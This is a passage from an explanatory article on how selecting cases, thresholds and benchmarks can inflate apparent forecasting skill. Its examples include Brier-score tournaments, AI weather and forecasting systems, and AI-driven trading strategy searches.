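For the same 20-point edge, this rule bets 22% of the money at a price of 10 cents and 67% at 70 cents, so it puts less on long shots. It also assumes that the trader's probability is exactly right. In Gu and colleagues' test, betting the full Kelly share wiped out the starting money for many models. Raven-Agent bets a quarter of the Kelly share, with further limits. In one case, it put the chance that oil would not reach $100 by the end of March 2026 at 82%, when the market price was 34.6 cents. The full Kelly share was 72.5% of the money, and Raven-Agent proposed betting 18.1%.

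The 15.9% return comes from only 42 bets. Wang and colleagues also looked at 90 earlier bets that their system had chosen, this time with $10 on each. All 132 bets together returned 5.9%, with a range of −4.5% to +16.1%, so the evidence that the filters alone can pick profitable bets is weak.

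## How the choice of cases can create apparent skill

A score depends on the questions as well as on the forecaster. The calibrated forecaster with evenly spread probabilities nearly halved its Brier score by withholding its weakest forecasts, although it knew no more about any case than before. A forecaster can get the same kind of improvement by avoiding hard questions, and a scorer can produce it by selecting certain cases once the outcomes are known.

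### Two forecasters and two sets of questions

Suppose a tournament has 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Forecaster A answers all of them. Forecaster B answers only the easy ones, and does worse than A on each.

| | Brier score on easy questions | Brier score on hard questions | Average over questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Forecaster B | 0.06 | no forecasts | 0.06 |

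By average score, B looks more than twice as good as A, but A did better than B on every question B answered. A's average is worse only because A also answered the hard questions, where even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would score badly. For example, if an event has a 40% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 40%, and its expected Brier score is 0.24.

Comparing forecasters at equal coverage can still mislead if they choose different questions. If one forecaster answers only the easier half of a set and another answers only the harder half, their coverage is the same, but the second could look far worse even with more skill.

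### Tournaments that reward skipping questions

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) work out which questions a forecaster should skip to get the best average Brier score. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q has an expected score of q × (1 − q). Answering is expected to improve the average only if this is lower than the average so far. With an average of 0.13, like A's, the forecaster should skip every question with a probability between 15% and 85%. With an average of 0.06, the range to skip is 6% to 94%, so a forecaster with a better average has fewer questions worth answering.

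Some forecasts are certain to worsen a forecaster's average score. A 40% forecast scores 0.16 at best, when the event doesn't happen. If a forecaster's average is 0.13, any forecast between 36% and 64% will make it worse, whatever the outcome.

These incentives matter because rankings can affect who gets recruited. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruits its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of forecasters on its public platform. Sempere and Lawsen argue that a platform whose users need answers to particular questions should not reward skill at finding easy ones.

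Choosing questions well can also be a sign of real ability. Merkle, Steyvers, Mellers and Tetlock (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, extended a statistical model of forecasting ability to include which questions each person chose to answer as well as how well they did, and concluded that both matter. Someone who knows the limits of their knowledge will skip questions they would do badly on, but an average score doesn't show whether they did this or just picked easy questions.

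### Four remedies and their flaws

Scorers can adjust for missing forecasts in several ways, which can give different results. In the example, suppose the crowd's combined forecast scores 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.18 on the hard ones.

| Method | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the questions each answered | 0.13 | 0.06 | B |
| Average over the questions both answered | 0.04 | 0.06 | A |
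| Average difference from the crowd | 0.015 worse | 0.010 worse | B |
| Average with the crowd's forecast filling the gaps | 0.13 | 0.12 | B |
| Difference from the crowd, shrunk by participation | 0.010 worse | 0.005 worse | B |

Comparing forecasters only on shared questions is the cleanest method, and it correctly puts A ahead. But it leaves out A's forecasts on the other 50 questions. In a large tournament where people choose which questions to answer, two forecasters may share few questions or none.

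Scoring relative to the crowd adjusts for difficulty, since a hard question is usually hard for everyone. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people on the same question. This also adjusts for timing, because forecasts usually become easier as the deadline approaches. In the example, though, the method favours B, because A trailed the crowd by 0.04 on the hard questions and B did not forecast any of them. If the crowd had scored 0.25 on the hard questions, A would have come out ahead on this measure and on both of those below it.

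Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd still gives them reasons to skip questions. If the crowd puts an event at 5% and a forecaster knows that it won't happen, a forecast of 0% beats the crowd's score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering this question would lower a good forecaster's average.

Adding up the relative scores removes this problem but rewards people for copying the crowd. Some platforms compare a forecaster's score with the average score of the other participants, and anyone can beat that average by forecasting the crowd's mean. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while someone who copies their mean of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.40 and the copier scores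 0.36. The copier beats the average by 0.04 either way, and would beat it by some amount on every question where people disagree. One top-50 forecaster on Metaculus thought that copying the community median there could take a new user into the top 100 within a few months.

Ranking by total score also favors forecasters who answer more questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that an AI bot finished 33rd in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. That put it in the top 3% of 1,130 participants, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions.

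Filling the gaps with the crowd's forecasts measures how well someone would do by using B's forecasts where they exist and the crowd's everywhere else. They would score 0.12, slightly better than using A for everything. This is useful to a reader who has access to the crowd's forecasts, but it gives B credit for the crowd's accuracy. With the gaps filled this way, someone who answered nothing would score 0.115, better than both A and B.

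Shrinking pulls the scores of people with few forecasts towards the crowd's. In the table, each forecaster's difference from the crowd is multiplied by n ÷ (n + 50), where n is the number of questions answered. This limits the credit for lucky streaks. Someone who beat the crowd by 0.05 gets credit for 0.008 if they answered ten questions and 0.04 if they answered 200. But shrinking also reduces the penalty for bad forecasters who answer few questions, and the number 50 is arbitrary. Requiring a minimum level of participation is simpler but discards data. Karvetski and colleagues had 3,533 records, each covering one forecaster over one season, and only 1,770 met their activity requirements.

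### Base rates among the retained cases

The selected cases may have a different base rate from the full set. If a share-price model gives its strongest signals in rising markets, most of its retained forecasts will be "up", and most will be right, even if the model can't distinguish days when prices rise from days when they fall within those markets. A selective hit rate therefore needs to be compared with the hit rate from always predicting the more common outcome on the same cases.

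Choosing a long forecasting horizon can also create apparent skill. In *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) predicted whether 14 large US shares would gain or lose over 30 to 365 trading days, with test data ending in mid-2016.

| Trading days ahead | Model's hit rate | Hit rate of always predicting a gain |
|---|---|---|
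| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% |
| 252 | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% |

Share prices rose so steadily in this period that always predicting a gain was right slightly more often than the model, which had a hit rate of 97.6%. Mostafa and colleagues point out that the model trailed this rule at every horizon. They also note that consecutive 365-day forecasts cover nearly the same days, so the test contains far fewer independent outcomes than forecasts.

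Their results for individual shares suggest that some of the models hardly distinguished between cases. On 12 of the 14 shares, the 30-day hit rates of the two simpler models they tested add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always predicted a gain and the other always predicted a loss. On nine of those shares, the main model had the same hit rate as the simpler model that apparently always predicted a gain.

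Other recent studies also compare a model with a simple rule. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to forecast the results of machine-learning experiments. On 30 follow-up experiments with four possible outcomes, it was right 11 times, the same as always choosing the most common outcome. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide how much of a portfolio to hold in cash. It chose 5% on nearly every one of 119 dates, and always holding 5% gave a similar return.

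A constant rule can have an unfair advantage too. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on simulated worlds, which researchers can replay 1,000 times to find the true probability of an event. In a city-building game, they selected 940 questions with a true probability of 5% or less. None of the 24 models beat a constant forecast of 5%. The models overestimated these rare events, with average forecasts of 5% to 30% against an average true probability of 1.5%. But the constant forecast also benefited from the 5% limit used to select the questions, which the models didn't know. Sixteen of the 24 models beat a base rate taken from similar questions in other cities.

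A fair comparison rule therefore uses only what a forecaster could have known in advance. It can use the fact that shares usually rise, but not the fact that the questions were selected because the event was unlikely, unless the forecasters also knew this.

### Low error with no model at all

Two theorems show how much a forecaster can gain just by choosing when to forecast. Both apply to any sequence of zeros and ones, such as dry and rainy days, as long as the sequence does not react to the forecaster's choices.

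*High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Drucker, 2013) describes a frog that wants to cross a road once. In the long run, cars pass in at most a small share of moments, say 5%, but in an arbitrary pattern that the frog doesn't know. Drucker proved that by choosing its moment with a suitable random method, the frog can cross safely with a probability as close to 95% as desired, which is as well as it would do if cars arrived independently at random.

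Drucker also studied a game in which the forecaster watches the sequence, chooses when to stop, and predicts the share of ones in the next stretch, whose length they also choose. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant found in *A Theory of Selective Prediction* (2019) that, for a sequence of n days, the best achievable expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ log n.

A simple method achieves this rate when n is a power of two. The forecaster picks a window length at random from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n/2, divides the sequence into blocks twice that long, and picks a block at random. The forecaster then watches the first half of the block and predicts that the second half will have the same share of ones. For the eight days 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the errors are as follows.

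| Window length | Share of ones in the first and second halves of each block | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 and 1; 0 and 1; 0 and 0; 0 and 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 days | 1 and 0.5; 0 and 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 days | 0.75 and 0 | 0.5625 |

The average over the three window lengths is 0.31. To see why it can't be much larger, let V(L) be the average squared share of ones over all blocks of length L. If the two halves of a block have shares a and b, then

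(a² + b²) ÷ 2 − ((a + b) ÷ 2)² = (a − b)² ÷ 4.

The average squared error at window length L is therefore 4 × [V(L) − V(2L)]. When we add this up over all window lengths, everything cancels except 4 × [V(1) − V(n)]. This equals 4 × (s − s²), where s is the share of ones in the whole sequence, and is never more than 1. There are log₂ n window lengths, so the expected squared error is at most 1 ÷ log₂ n. A sequence can change as strongly as possible from day to day or from year to year, but not both.

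The guarantee is weak in practice. With 1,024 days, the squared error is at most 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 32 percentage points, and halving that limit takes over a million days. But the method has no model of the process and uses only the days it has just observed. Analysts who choose both when to forecast and what period to forecast may owe part of their accuracy to that freedom, so they should be compared with a simple rule that has the same freedom.

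### Filtering by forecast and filtering by outcome

A threshold on signal strength selects cases by the forecast, so anyone can apply it before the outcome is known, and the outcomes that follow are a fair test. Selecting cases by the outcome, which is only possible afterward, distorts the scores of even a perfect forecaster.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to illustrate the problem. Suppose a shop correctly forecasts that it will sell ten punnets of strawberries a day on average. The forecast will be too low on every day it sells 15 and too high on every day it sells five. A manager who examines only the days when strawberries ran out will conclude that the forecasts are biased. The forecast for any product that sold nothing on a given day must also have been too high, because forecasts of average sales are never negative.

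Tichy's solution is to group cases by forecast. If the shop looks at all the products it forecast to sell about ten units and finds that they sold about ten on average, its forecasts are unbiased at that level. The same grouping is the usual test of calibration for probability forecasts.

The studies of European winter weather and of earnings announcements described earlier both filtered by outcome.

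### The forecaster's dilemma

The public usually chooses which forecasts to examine based on what happened afterwards. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were later acquitted. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if people check forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy.

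Suppose a financial crisis happens in 10 years out of 100. One economist forecasts a 10% chance of a crisis every year, and another forecasts a 100% chance every year.

| Years scored | Always 10% | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 crisis years | 0.81 | 0 |
| All 100 years | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The second economist has a perfect record in the crisis years but a very poor one overall. The "dilemma" is that the first economist must choose between honest forecasts and a good reputation.

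Lerch and colleagues also simulated a quantity made up of a predictable part and random noise, with the noise accounting for two-thirds of the variance. One forecaster knows the predictable part exactly, so nobody could do better. A second always forecasts the average, zero. The third, called the extremist, adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, a large and unjustified exaggeration.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
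|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist beats the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, because most such outcomes owe a lot to unpredictable noise. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. Grouping the cases by forecast instead shows that the extremist's forecasts are too high. When the perfect forecaster predicts 2, the outcome averages 2, but when the extremist predicts 2, it averages −0.5.

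This is also why a forecaster's errors seem to grow with the size of the event. In this simulation, the perfect forecast averages a third of the outcome, so it falls short by an average of 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and 2.67 when the outcome is 4.

Lerch and colleagues see no obvious fix for forecasts that consist of a single number. For forecasts that give probabilities, the valid alternative is to keep all the cases and change what the score emphasizes. The scorer sets a threshold u in advance, such as a record temperature, and calculates

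score = ∫ (P(z) − o(z))² dz, over all values z above u,

where P(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will exceed z, and o(z) is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. This adds up Brier scores for every temperature above the record and ignores everything below it. If the record falls, a forecaster who gave it little chance pays a penalty. If it doesn't fall, a forecaster who gave it a high chance also pays, so constant alarm no longer helps. Statisticians call this a threshold-weighted score.

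### Record-breaking weather in 2022

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) applies this method to a dispute about AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues had found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and by more when the records fell by a wider margin. They concluded that such models struggle with conditions beyond their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that the pattern does not prove this, because these models produce a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and even an ideal forecast of that kind will underestimate events selected for being extreme.

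They therefore tested four newer AI systems, which give probabilities by producing many possible forecasts, against the equivalent physics-based system from ECMWF, the European weather centre. They took the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2021 as the records, and scored forecasts of land temperatures and winds in 2022. For forecasts two days ahead, all four AI systems had better threshold-weighted scores than ECMWF's system, by 18–34% for record heat and 34–41% for record cold. Three were also better for record wind, by 16–19%, and the fourth was 29% worse.

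The table compares two-day-ahead heat forecasts from Google's WeatherNext 2 and the ECMWF system. Scoring only the heat records that were actually broken would have changed the ranking.

| Threshold | Threshold-weighted score, all cases | Ordinary score, only where the threshold was passed |
|---|---|---|
| The old record | WeatherNext 2 better by 20.8% | WeatherNext 2 worse by 3.1% |
| Far beyond the old record (two standard deviations of the yearly extremes) | WeatherNext 2 better by 60.9% | WeatherNext 2 worse by 17.9% |

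The ECMWF system did better where extreme heat occurred partly because it forecast extreme heat too often. It gave temperatures far beyond the record about eight times the probability that their frequency justified, while WeatherNext 2 gave them about two-thirds of the right probability. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage in forecasting whether the old record would be broken came from cases where it wasn't, so the advantage mainly reflects fewer false alarms rather than better forecasts of the records that happened. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but someone preparing for a heatwave may care more about how well a system forecasts the records that do happen.

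The evidence is limited because only 28 cases passed the far threshold for heat, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. The results also depend on which data set counts as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues checked the forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis, three of the four AI systems generally did worse than ECMWF's system at the old heat records, though their scores improved at higher thresholds.

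### An AI system that edged ahead of the crowd

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* describes a system that forecast clearly worse than the crowd overall but slightly better on a selected set of questions. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the system around GPT-4. It searched for news articles, wrote out its reasoning, and combined six forecasts into one. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, at up to five dates per question, and compared it with the crowd's forecast on the same date.

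Across all the questions, the crowd clearly did better than the system. But on an earlier set of questions, used for tuning, the system had done relatively well in three situations: when the crowd was uncertain, when the question had only recently opened, and when the search found many relevant articles. The researchers then scored the system on the test questions that met these conditions.

| Forecasts scored | AI system | Crowd |
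|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd's forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three of the five dates | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The system beat the crowd on the forecasts that met all three conditions, which made up 22% of all forecasts and came from 43% of the questions. This comparison avoids several of the problems above because the system and the crowd answered the same questions, the conditions depended only on information available at the time, and the researchers chose the conditions using other data.

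The result is still narrow. Both scores are close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. The main condition selects questions on which the crowd was unsure, and a calibrated crowd whose forecasts all lie between 30% and 70% can't expect a score better than 0.21. The system forecast slightly better than the crowd on questions where the crowd knew almost nothing, but the crowd was better overall by 0.03, so its lead on the remaining forecasts must have been larger than that.

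Chance could also explain the win. Halawi and colleagues call the difference significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two. They also acknowledge that treating repeated forecasts on the same question as independent probably makes their standard errors too small.

The three conditions helped less on the test questions than on the tuning questions. When the crowd was uncertain, the system's lead over it fell from 0.047 to 0.002. On test questions with at least five articles, the crowd's lead was slightly larger than on the full set. We should expect this pattern if part of the system's earlier success under these conditions was luck.

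The stronger evidence that the system has useful information comes from combining its forecasts with the crowd's. Across all questions, a weighted average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146. When all three conditions held, a simple average of the two scored 0.237, better than either alone. The system could therefore improve the crowd's forecast even though it was worse than the crowd overall.

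### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI forecasters have improved greatly since then, and the best are now about as good as the best human forecasters. The most direct evidence is a contest on Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points.

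This comparison is head-to-head, so neither side gains an advantage by choosing easier questions. But the choice of bots matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a less direct comparison. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

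The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the newest models and the original superforecasters had no questions in common, as its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains. The ranking therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. This is a more elaborate version of scoring relative to the crowd, and the institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that climate records or sports databases can settle some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts.

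Copying is another concern, as it was on the human platforms. On market questions, ForecastBench can give a model the current market price, and a model that repeats the price will score well without any skill. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had received. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none was reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price reliably, so this test doesn't separate the best AI from the best humans either.

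AI agents have also done well in open tournaments, and in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026 for a firmer comparison on ForecastBench.

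## How the choice of threshold can create apparent skill

The unfair comparisons in the previous section arose mostly because forecasters answered different questions, but the choice of threshold can also make a single forecaster look more skilled than they are on a single set of cases. A strict threshold leaves few forecasts, so luck has a large effect on the hit rate. A forecaster who tries many thresholds and reports the best will usually report one whose hit rate was raised by luck.

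### Few signals, wide intervals

A forecaster who gets eight out of ten strong signals right has a hit rate of 80%, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in 18. The Wilson interval is a standard range for the true rate behind an observed one. It contains every true hit rate p for which the observed rate h is within 1.96 standard errors:

|h − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

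where n is the number of forecasts. For eight hits in ten, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. For 40 hits in 50, it runs from 67% to 89%.

Taylor (2026), in *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model*, tested a pattern popular with amateur traders on futures tied to the Nasdaq-100, a US share index. Only six trades in 1,140 trading days met all nine of Taylor's conditions. Three of the six made money, and the Wilson interval for the win rate is 19% to 81%, which is too wide to tell whether the method is good or bad.

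We can also work out how many signals it takes to tell a real hit rate from 50%. The usual standard is a test that a coin-tosser would pass only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing it, a forecaster with a true hit rate h needs about

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(h(1 − h))) ÷ (h − 0.5)]²

forecasts. For h = 58%, this is about 300. In the normal model with r = 0.1, the strongest tenth of signals has a hit rate of about 58%, so collecting 300 of them takes 3,000 cases, or 12 years of daily forecasts. The table gives the same calculation for the other thresholds.

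| Cases kept | Hit rate | Signals needed | Cases needed | Years of daily trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.2% | 1,900 | 1,900 | 8 |
| Strongest half | 55.1% | 750 | 1,500 | 6 |
| Strongest tenth | 58.2% | 290 | 2,900 | 12 |
| Strongest hundredth | 61.4% | 150 | 15,000 | 60 |

The strictest threshold has the highest hit rate, but it takes by far the longest to show that the forecaster has any skill.

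Brier scores are also noisy in small samples. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is always ten points off. If the true probabilities are near 50%, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of getting the better average score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. By MacKay's rule for comparing two real forecasters, if their probabilities typically differ by 0.1, one must lead by more than 0.02 in average score over 100 questions before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If a threshold keeps only 25 of those questions, the same rule requires a lead of more than 0.04.

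These calculations assume that the forecasts are independent, but strong signals often come in bursts. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026), a neural network predicted the direction of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using a threshold set on earlier data. It traded on 69% of days in calm periods and 89% in volatile ones. On simulated prices with nothing to predict, the figures were 69% and 79%, so volatility alone produced bursts of signals.

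If n forecasts come in bursts of m, and hits within a burst have correlation c, they are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c) independent forecasts. With 300 forecasts in bursts of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that is 81. A hit rate of 58% would have an interval of 52–63% with 300 independent forecasts, but 47–68% with 81. Overlapping forecast periods have a similar effect, as with the 365-day share forecasts described earlier. Daily forecasts of a 30-day price move number about 250 a year but cover only about eight separate periods.

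### The best of many groups

Suppose a forecaster makes 500 forecasts by tossing a coin, gives each one a random strength, and sorts them by strength into ten groups of 50. The hit rate of each group has a standard deviation of √(0.25 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. The highest of the ten hit rates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of 50%, or about 61%. With smaller groups, the highest hit rate would be higher still on average.

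| How the 500 coin tosses are split | Average hit rate of the best group |
|---|---|
| 1 group of 500 | 50% |
| 10 groups of 50 | 61% |
| 20 groups of 25 | 68% |
| 50 groups of 10 | 84% |

Forecasters often vary more than the threshold. With ten thresholds, four forecasting horizons and five subgroups of cases, they have 200 results to choose from. If they have no skill, about ten will pass a 5% test by luck.

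Hit rates at different thresholds will probably be correlated, because thresholds are usually nested. The strongest 20% of forecasts include the strongest 10%, so a lucky run among the strongest signals raises both hit rates. For a forecaster with no skill, the correlation between the hit rates of two nested sets is the square root of the smaller size divided by the larger. It is 0.71 for 50 forecasts within 100, and 0.95 for 450 within 500. Testing an extra threshold therefore adds less chance of finding a high hit rate by luck than testing a separate group of forecasts would.

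Medical statisticians calculated the size of this effect for clinical trials, in which researchers may test the results repeatedly as patients are added. Lowering a threshold in equal steps adds forecasts in the same way. The table compares figures from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, with Nikolopoulos's simulations of how often the best of several independent, worthless strategies passed a 5% test.

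| Number of tests | False positives, nested data | False positives, independent strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 22% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |

Nesting halves the problem at ten thresholds, but a fine enough search still finds a false result very often. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) describes cancer studies that tried every observed level of a tumour marker as a cut-off and reported the one that best separated patients with good and bad outcomes. This method gives false positives about 40% of the time. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong if there is no real effect. Altman calculates that a p-value of 0.002 from such a search corresponds to only about 0.05 after correction. In one breast cancer study, correcting for the search raised the p-value of one marker from 0.022 to 0.29 and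 that of another from 0.003 to 0.06.

In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a result by searching for the best cut-off in the activity of a gene that earlier work had linked to survival with a brain cancer. Patients above the cut-off had an 83% higher death rate (p = 0.004), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the search. Without a cut-off, pooled data from three groups of patients showed no clear link between the gene's activity and survival.

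### A simulated search with nothing to find

Nikolopoulos also tested how thresholds affect a search over many forecasting models. In each of 1,000 simulations with unpredictable returns, a researcher picked the one of 1,000 candidate models with the best record on earlier data, then tested it on later data not used in the choice, a method called walk-forward testing. The score was the average return divided by its standard error, ignoring the sign. A single model with no skill scores 0.8 on average, and a score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

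When the candidates were independent, the best one averaged about 3.5 on the earlier data, with or without a threshold. Thresholds mattered when the candidates were near-copies of each other, as they would be if a researcher adjusted the settings of one model. When any two models' signals had a correlation of 0.9, the 1,000 candidates were equivalent to 1.24 independent ones. This number is K² divided by the sum of the squared entries in the correlation matrix of K candidates, so it is 1 for exact copies and K for unrelated models.

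| Trading rule | Equivalent independent candidates | Best score on earlier data | Same model on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet in proportion to the signal | 1.24 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Equal bets on every signal | 1.97 | 2.50 | 0.79 |
| Equal bets, threshold 1 | 1.91 | 2.42 | 0.79 |
| Equal bets, threshold 2 | 3.34 | 2.63 | 0.86 |
| Adaptive threshold, 90% level | 2.60 | 2.62 | 0.80 |
| Adaptive threshold, 95% level | 3.20 | 2.66 | 0.82 |

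A strict threshold makes similar models behave differently, because two models may both give strong signals on a day when only one reaches the threshold and trades. Their records then differ more, so the search has more distinct results to choose from. With a threshold, the best score rose from 1.82, which would fail the 5% test, to between 2.27 and 2.66 in the main comparison, which would pass.

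The rule in the second row bets on every signal and already scored 2.50, so most of that rise did not come from abstaining. A threshold of 1 slightly lowered that score, and a threshold of 2 slightly raised it. Each search used one threshold for all its candidates, so the experiment leaves out the extra luck that comes from searching over thresholds too.

On later data, the chosen model scored about 0.8 under every rule, the same as a worthless model picked at random. The threshold improved the score only on the data the researcher had used to make the choice.

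### Strategies found by an AI agent

An AI agent can try a hundred strategies before anyone sees a result. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) describes a system that records every strategy the agent tests and corrects the best result for the number of attempts. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large US shares, using data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the shares.

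The correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the result with the best that N worthless strategies would be expected to produce by luck. This bar is

s × [0.42 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.72 × N))],

where s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The system had recorded 102 trials, including a few benchmarks, which makes the bracket 2.54. The bar was 1.21, so s was about 0.48. With five years of data, and ignoring an adjustment for unusual return patterns, the deflated ratio is

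Φ((1.69 − 1.21) × √5) = Φ(1.07) = 86%.

Gencay requires 95%. Without the correction for the search, the same calculation gives over 99.9%.

Gencay also estimates the probability of backtest overfitting, where a backtest is a trial of a strategy on past data. The method divides the search period into 16 blocks and considers all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. For each choice, it finds the strategy that did best on those eight blocks and ranks it on the other eight. The probability of overfitting is the share of choices in which that strategy ranks below the median, which should be around 50% if no strategy has skill. A forecaster can apply both methods to thresholds by treating each threshold as a separate strategy.

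| Search | Sharpe ratio of the best strategy, search period | Same strategy, later period | Probability of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, US shares | 1.69 | 0.18 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, US shares | 0.44 | −0.33 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1, 39 funds holding shares, bonds and other assets | 0.37 | −0.23 | 80% |

The 80% probability of overfitting was a correct warning, but the 1% probability was misleading. Most of GPT-4.1's share strategies lost money, so the winning strategy still outranked them after losing nearly all of its advantage. Likewise, a low probability of overfitting for a set of thresholds means that the chosen threshold is better than the others, but it is little evidence of whether any of them is useful.

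None of the AI's strategies had a later Sharpe ratio that was reliably above zero. In the fund experiment, only two passive investments passed this test, an S&P 500 fund and equal holdings of all 39 funds. But failing it is weak evidence that a strategy has no value. In five shorter searches, GPT-4.1's best strategies all made money on later data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but four years was too short to rule out luck. Gencay estimates that confirming a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 takes about 11 years. Both AI models were weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the experiment shows more about how to evaluate a search than about what AI can find.

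### Six subgroups and the wrong benchmark

Taylor's study of Nasdaq futures shows how to correct for testing several subgroups, and what the correction leaves out. In the pattern Taylor tested, a break below the overnight price range during London trading hours is a signal that the price will rise, and a break above it is a signal that the price will fall. Taylor split 484 signals by direction and by whether the market was in an uptrend, a downtrend or neither. A signal was right if the price at 4 p.m. in New York was on the predicted side of the midpoint of the overnight range. In the table, "higher" means above that midpoint.

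| Trend | Signal | Days | Hit rate (95% interval) | How often the price closed higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | up | 112 | 61.6% (52–70%) | 61.6% |
| Up | down | 153 | 24.8% (19–32%) | 75.2% |
| Down | up | 71 | 29.6% (20–41%) | 29.6% |
| Down | down | 72 | 70.8% (60–80%) | 29.2% |
| Neither | up | 43 | 37.2% (24–52%) | 37.2% |
| Neither | down | 33 | 42.4% (27–59%) | 57.6% |

Taylor used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. With six tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 6, the next smallest with twice that, and so on. Four of the six subgroups passed, all in uptrends or downtrends.

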